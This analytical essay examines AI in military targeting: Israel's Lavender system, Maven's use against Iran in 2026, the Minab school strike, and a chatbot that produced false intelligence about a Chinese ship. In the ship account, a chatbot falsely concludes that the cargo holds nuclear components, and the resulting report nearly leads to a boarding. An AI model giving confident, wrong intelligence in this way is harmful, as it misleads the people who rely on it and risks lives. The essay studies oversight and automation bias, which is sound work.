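The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates how likely individual people are to belong to an armed group. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which relied on intelligence officers who spoke anonymously.

According to those officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The army approved it for wide use after intelligence staff checked a sample of its results and found about 90 per cent correct. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, repeats +972's report that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp".

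The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the claim that the checks took only seconds. They call it "likely incorrect" in a footnote, citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, and point instead to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. But a low threshold can easily coexist with hasty checks, because the threshold determines which names reach an officer, not how long the officer spends on each. The Post's reporting is still a reason to look harder at commanders' decisions.

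If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly on the list. This is not an estimate of how many people Israel killed by mistake, because nobody has published how many people on the list it attacked. Checking that a target was a man would have caught few of the errors, since most people the software mistook for fighters were probably men.

The officers in +972's account may not have overtrusted Lavender. They may have known that one name in ten was wrong and approved the names because the army had accepted that error rate. +972's sources also said that commanders allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians, a rule that better judgement of Lavender's accuracy would not have changed.

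The number of names did not make such short checks necessary either. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, or less than two weeks for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. An army may have only minutes to strike once it has located someone, but it can check who the person is beforehand.

If the military's account is right, each target was examined independently, and mistaken strikes would suggest poor intelligence or analysis. Deciding between the two accounts would require records of what officers looked at and for how long, which Israel has not released.

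### How Central Command used Maven against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied heavily on Maven. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That averages one every 86 seconds, but no one person had to decide that fast, because many people worked at once and had prepared some targets long before.

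The 13,000 targets in the first 38 days averaged about 340 a day, and the White House called them all legitimate. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that journalists found destroyed civilian facilities, which led critics to blame overreliance on AI. The destruction alone does not show that overreliance was the cause, since old intelligence or a stray missile could also have caused it.

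Maven sped up the work mainly by bringing it into one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The software can suggest targets, help rank them, and calculate the fuel and munitions a strike needs. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Defense One (2026) stresses that Claude is one component of Maven, in response to a report that the department had built a "Claude-based system" into its core decisions.

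Accounts differ on how much of the target selection the software did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources say AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, while fixed ones come from lists people have built over decades. Both accounts could be true if Maven "suggested" targets by ranking entries already on a list.

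An operator would need to check different things for a moving launcher and a fixed building. With a launcher, the main danger is that the software has misidentified it. Air Force Times cites defense department data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects overall and fewer than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 per cent overall for human analysts. The 2026 version may be much better. With a building, the software may recognise it correctly while the list is wrong about its current use.

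Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as intended, but that the people using them might be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, complained more broadly that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, which could have happened even if operators had judged every one of Maven's suggestions correctly.

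### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Iranian officials put the dead at 175, most of them students, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Albergotti reports more than 150.

The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) reported that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. Reuters also found a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of the pupils.

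A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible for the strike, the Times reported in March. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had given Central Command data that still labelled the building as military. According to Just Security, officers there reportedly used the data to set the missile's coordinates without checking it against current images. In the Washington Post's account, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a US official also thought an intelligence error had probably caused the strike. Newser summarises a different version, in which the target list described the building as a factory, possibly through confusion with a nearby arms depot. In both versions, the building had the wrong label before anyone planned the strike.

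A US intelligence analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

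Several other checks might have caught the mistake.

| Check | What it could have revealed | What reporters have established |
|---|---|---|
| Review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | New walls and a separate entrance, if reviewers compared old and new images | This is normal practice, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label |
| Software that compares satellite images | Small changes to the site | Reviewers can ask for this when something looks odd; it is unclear whether anyone did |
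| Target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence | The age of the data and perhaps the 2019 note | It is unclear whether Central Command used it |
| Advice from civilian-harm specialists | Whether the site was still military | The department had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, then refilled a handful of posts for the war |

The cuts to civilian-harm staff removed people who, Michigan Public (2026) reports, help commanders make sure that targets are military. Senators complained in a letter to Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the department had taken these specialists off the teams that develop targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that one of these staff members remained there, according to The Intercept (2026). ProPublica reports that positions were later refilled. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody could know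 whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch likewise rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake", arguing that the military had a duty to take feasible precautions whether or not it meant to hit a school.

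### Whether AI played a part in Minab

No published evidence shows that AI identified the school as a military target. Albergotti's sources, who are former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame the analysts who compiled and reviewed the target list. The department had issued no official statement on AI's role by July 2026, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The article accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but argues that AI can amplify such failures. Lawfare similarly argues that bad data was the likely cause and that AI spreads the consequences faster.

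Maven could have amplified the error by ranking the building as a target or putting it into a strike plan without anyone asking how old its label was. But staff could also have taken the target directly from the old list. Investigators have not published the target's history, so either is possible.

Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck the intelligence behind a recommendation before making it, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating describes. This does not prove that Maven recommended the school, because the company had good reason to make the change anyway. The upgrade may help, but only if Maven has access to the right information. It would not have found the 2019 note, which was in a tool that was not connected to Maven. An operator who saw that Maven had reviewed a target might trust the old label more, with no better evidence for it.

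Another argument is that the military used too little AI in Minab. Albergotti thinks software would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. If software had, for example, compared old and new images of 1,000 targets and flagged 50 that had changed, reviewers could have spent most of their time on those 50. This is a fair point for the adoption view, provided that somebody had the authority and time to remove a flagged target.

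The reviewers may have trusted the database too much. If they trusted an entry based on seven-year-old images as much as one based on images from last week, their trust had what Lee and See call poor resolution. Showing the date of the latest image beside each label would have helped them tell such entries apart, whether or not the system used AI.

### The hearing of 16 September 2026

In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They probably spoke at the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission planned to examine the human rights and humanitarian implications of military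 AI.

Minab illustrates the witnesses' warning even if AI had no part in it, though the warning is not evidence of what happened in any particular strike. A reviewer who sees only the label "military" can reject the target but has no reason to. Having a second officer approve the same label adds no new information. To give that officer a real chance of catching the error, the command would have to supply a recent image, the original intelligence or an opinion from someone who had not relied on the label.

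Lawfare is more optimistic, arguing that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and lacks only the institutional commitment. The department's decision to cut the civilian-harm teams it had built supports this view. But the disconnected databases suggest that the commitment would also have to include funding for dull, expensive technical work.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

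Two days after the hearing, CNN reported a mistake in which AI clearly played a part. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026).

According to CNN's account, as retold in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the chatbot drew on classified and public information and falsely concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to format the finding as a formal report, and sent it up the chain of command. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that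 the report then circulated across the US military.

Commanders believed the report and prepared to board the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined it more closely and discovered that the analyst had used AI to produce its contents and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that this account rests on four anonymous sources. Keating points out that the account doesn't make clear exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error came to light. We therefore can't tell whether a routine check caught the error late or one official happened to be suspicious. One source thought the incident "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would probably have caused a serious dispute with China, but we can only guess how China would have responded.

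Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That fits the analyst, who apparently accepted a false answer that checking the cargo data might have corrected. It fits the commanders less well, because they received a report that looked like any other, and nothing in CNN's account suggests they knew a chatbot had written it. They trusted the analyst, much as officers on the *Vincennes* trusted colleagues who reported that the airliner was diving. If the commanders did not know a chatbot was involved, a course on the weaknesses of chatbots would not have helped them.

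Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that long before AI, bad intelligence officers failed to explain the uncertainty in their sources. AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from. Formatting probably made this worse, because software can make a careless finding look as polished as a good one, while a clumsy report might have prompted someone to ask how carefully the analyst had worked.

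CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed services had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying targets. A useful rule would require analysts to mark each claim from AI and attach the supporting document. The mark alone might lead commanders to reject good reports because AI had helped write them. If the cargo manifest were attached, they could have someone read it before sending aircraft.

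### What better calibration could have prevented

| Case | What people relied on | Main failure, on present evidence | Effect of better-calibrated trust in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, if +972's sources are right | Names that the software had scored | Rules that accepted a known error rate and many civilian deaths | Small, unless officers had authority and time to reject names |
| Minab | An old label in a target database | Data, and checks that did not correct it | Probably none if AI had no part; doubt about the database might have helped |
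| Chinese ship | A chatbot's false conclusion | The chatbot's error, the analyst's overtrust and the lack of common guidelines | Large for the analyst, small for commanders who did not know about the chatbot |

The mistake involving the ship is the strongest argument for calibration training, because a more sceptical analyst could have stopped it at the first step. The later discovery shows that the military had the means to catch it. But the trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that training alone is an unreliable safeguard.

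Speed cannot explain all three cases, even though Maven and Lavender both let armed forces attack far more targets than before. Nobody corrected the entry for the Minab school between 2019 and 2026. Unlike a Patriot crew, US intelligence had years to identify its target, a stationary building.

The last reviewers may have missed it because they were rushed. Suppose 50 people had to review 1,000 targets before the first day's strikes, and each could work 20 hours in the final two days. They would have an hour per target, enough to compare two satellite images and search for the address. Five people would have six minutes per target, and would probably check only those that already looked suspicious. Central Command has not published how many reviewers it had. A commander who doubles the number of targets can keep the same standard of review by doubling the staff or allowing twice as much time.

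### What secrecy hides

The public total of 13,000 targets does not show how many of Maven's suggestions staff rejected, or why. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether operators exercised judgement or accepted whatever the software suggested. Even a complete list of targets would not show which ones Maven found and which it only helped to schedule.

The known cases are also an unusual selection. Minab became public because a missile killed children beside a base that journalists could examine in satellite images, and the ship became public because four people talked to CNN. A strike on the wrong house in a closed military area might go unnoticed, and a mistake that Maven helped an analyst avoid would too. These cases show how failures can happen, but not how often, or whether people without the software would have made fewer mistakes.

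The defense department could release some of the missing evidence without revealing how it finds targets. It could publish how many of the first day's 1,000 targets went through the optional vetting, how many targets reviewers removed, and how old the latest image of each target was. It could also say whether Maven recommended the school or only processed a target that people had already chosen.
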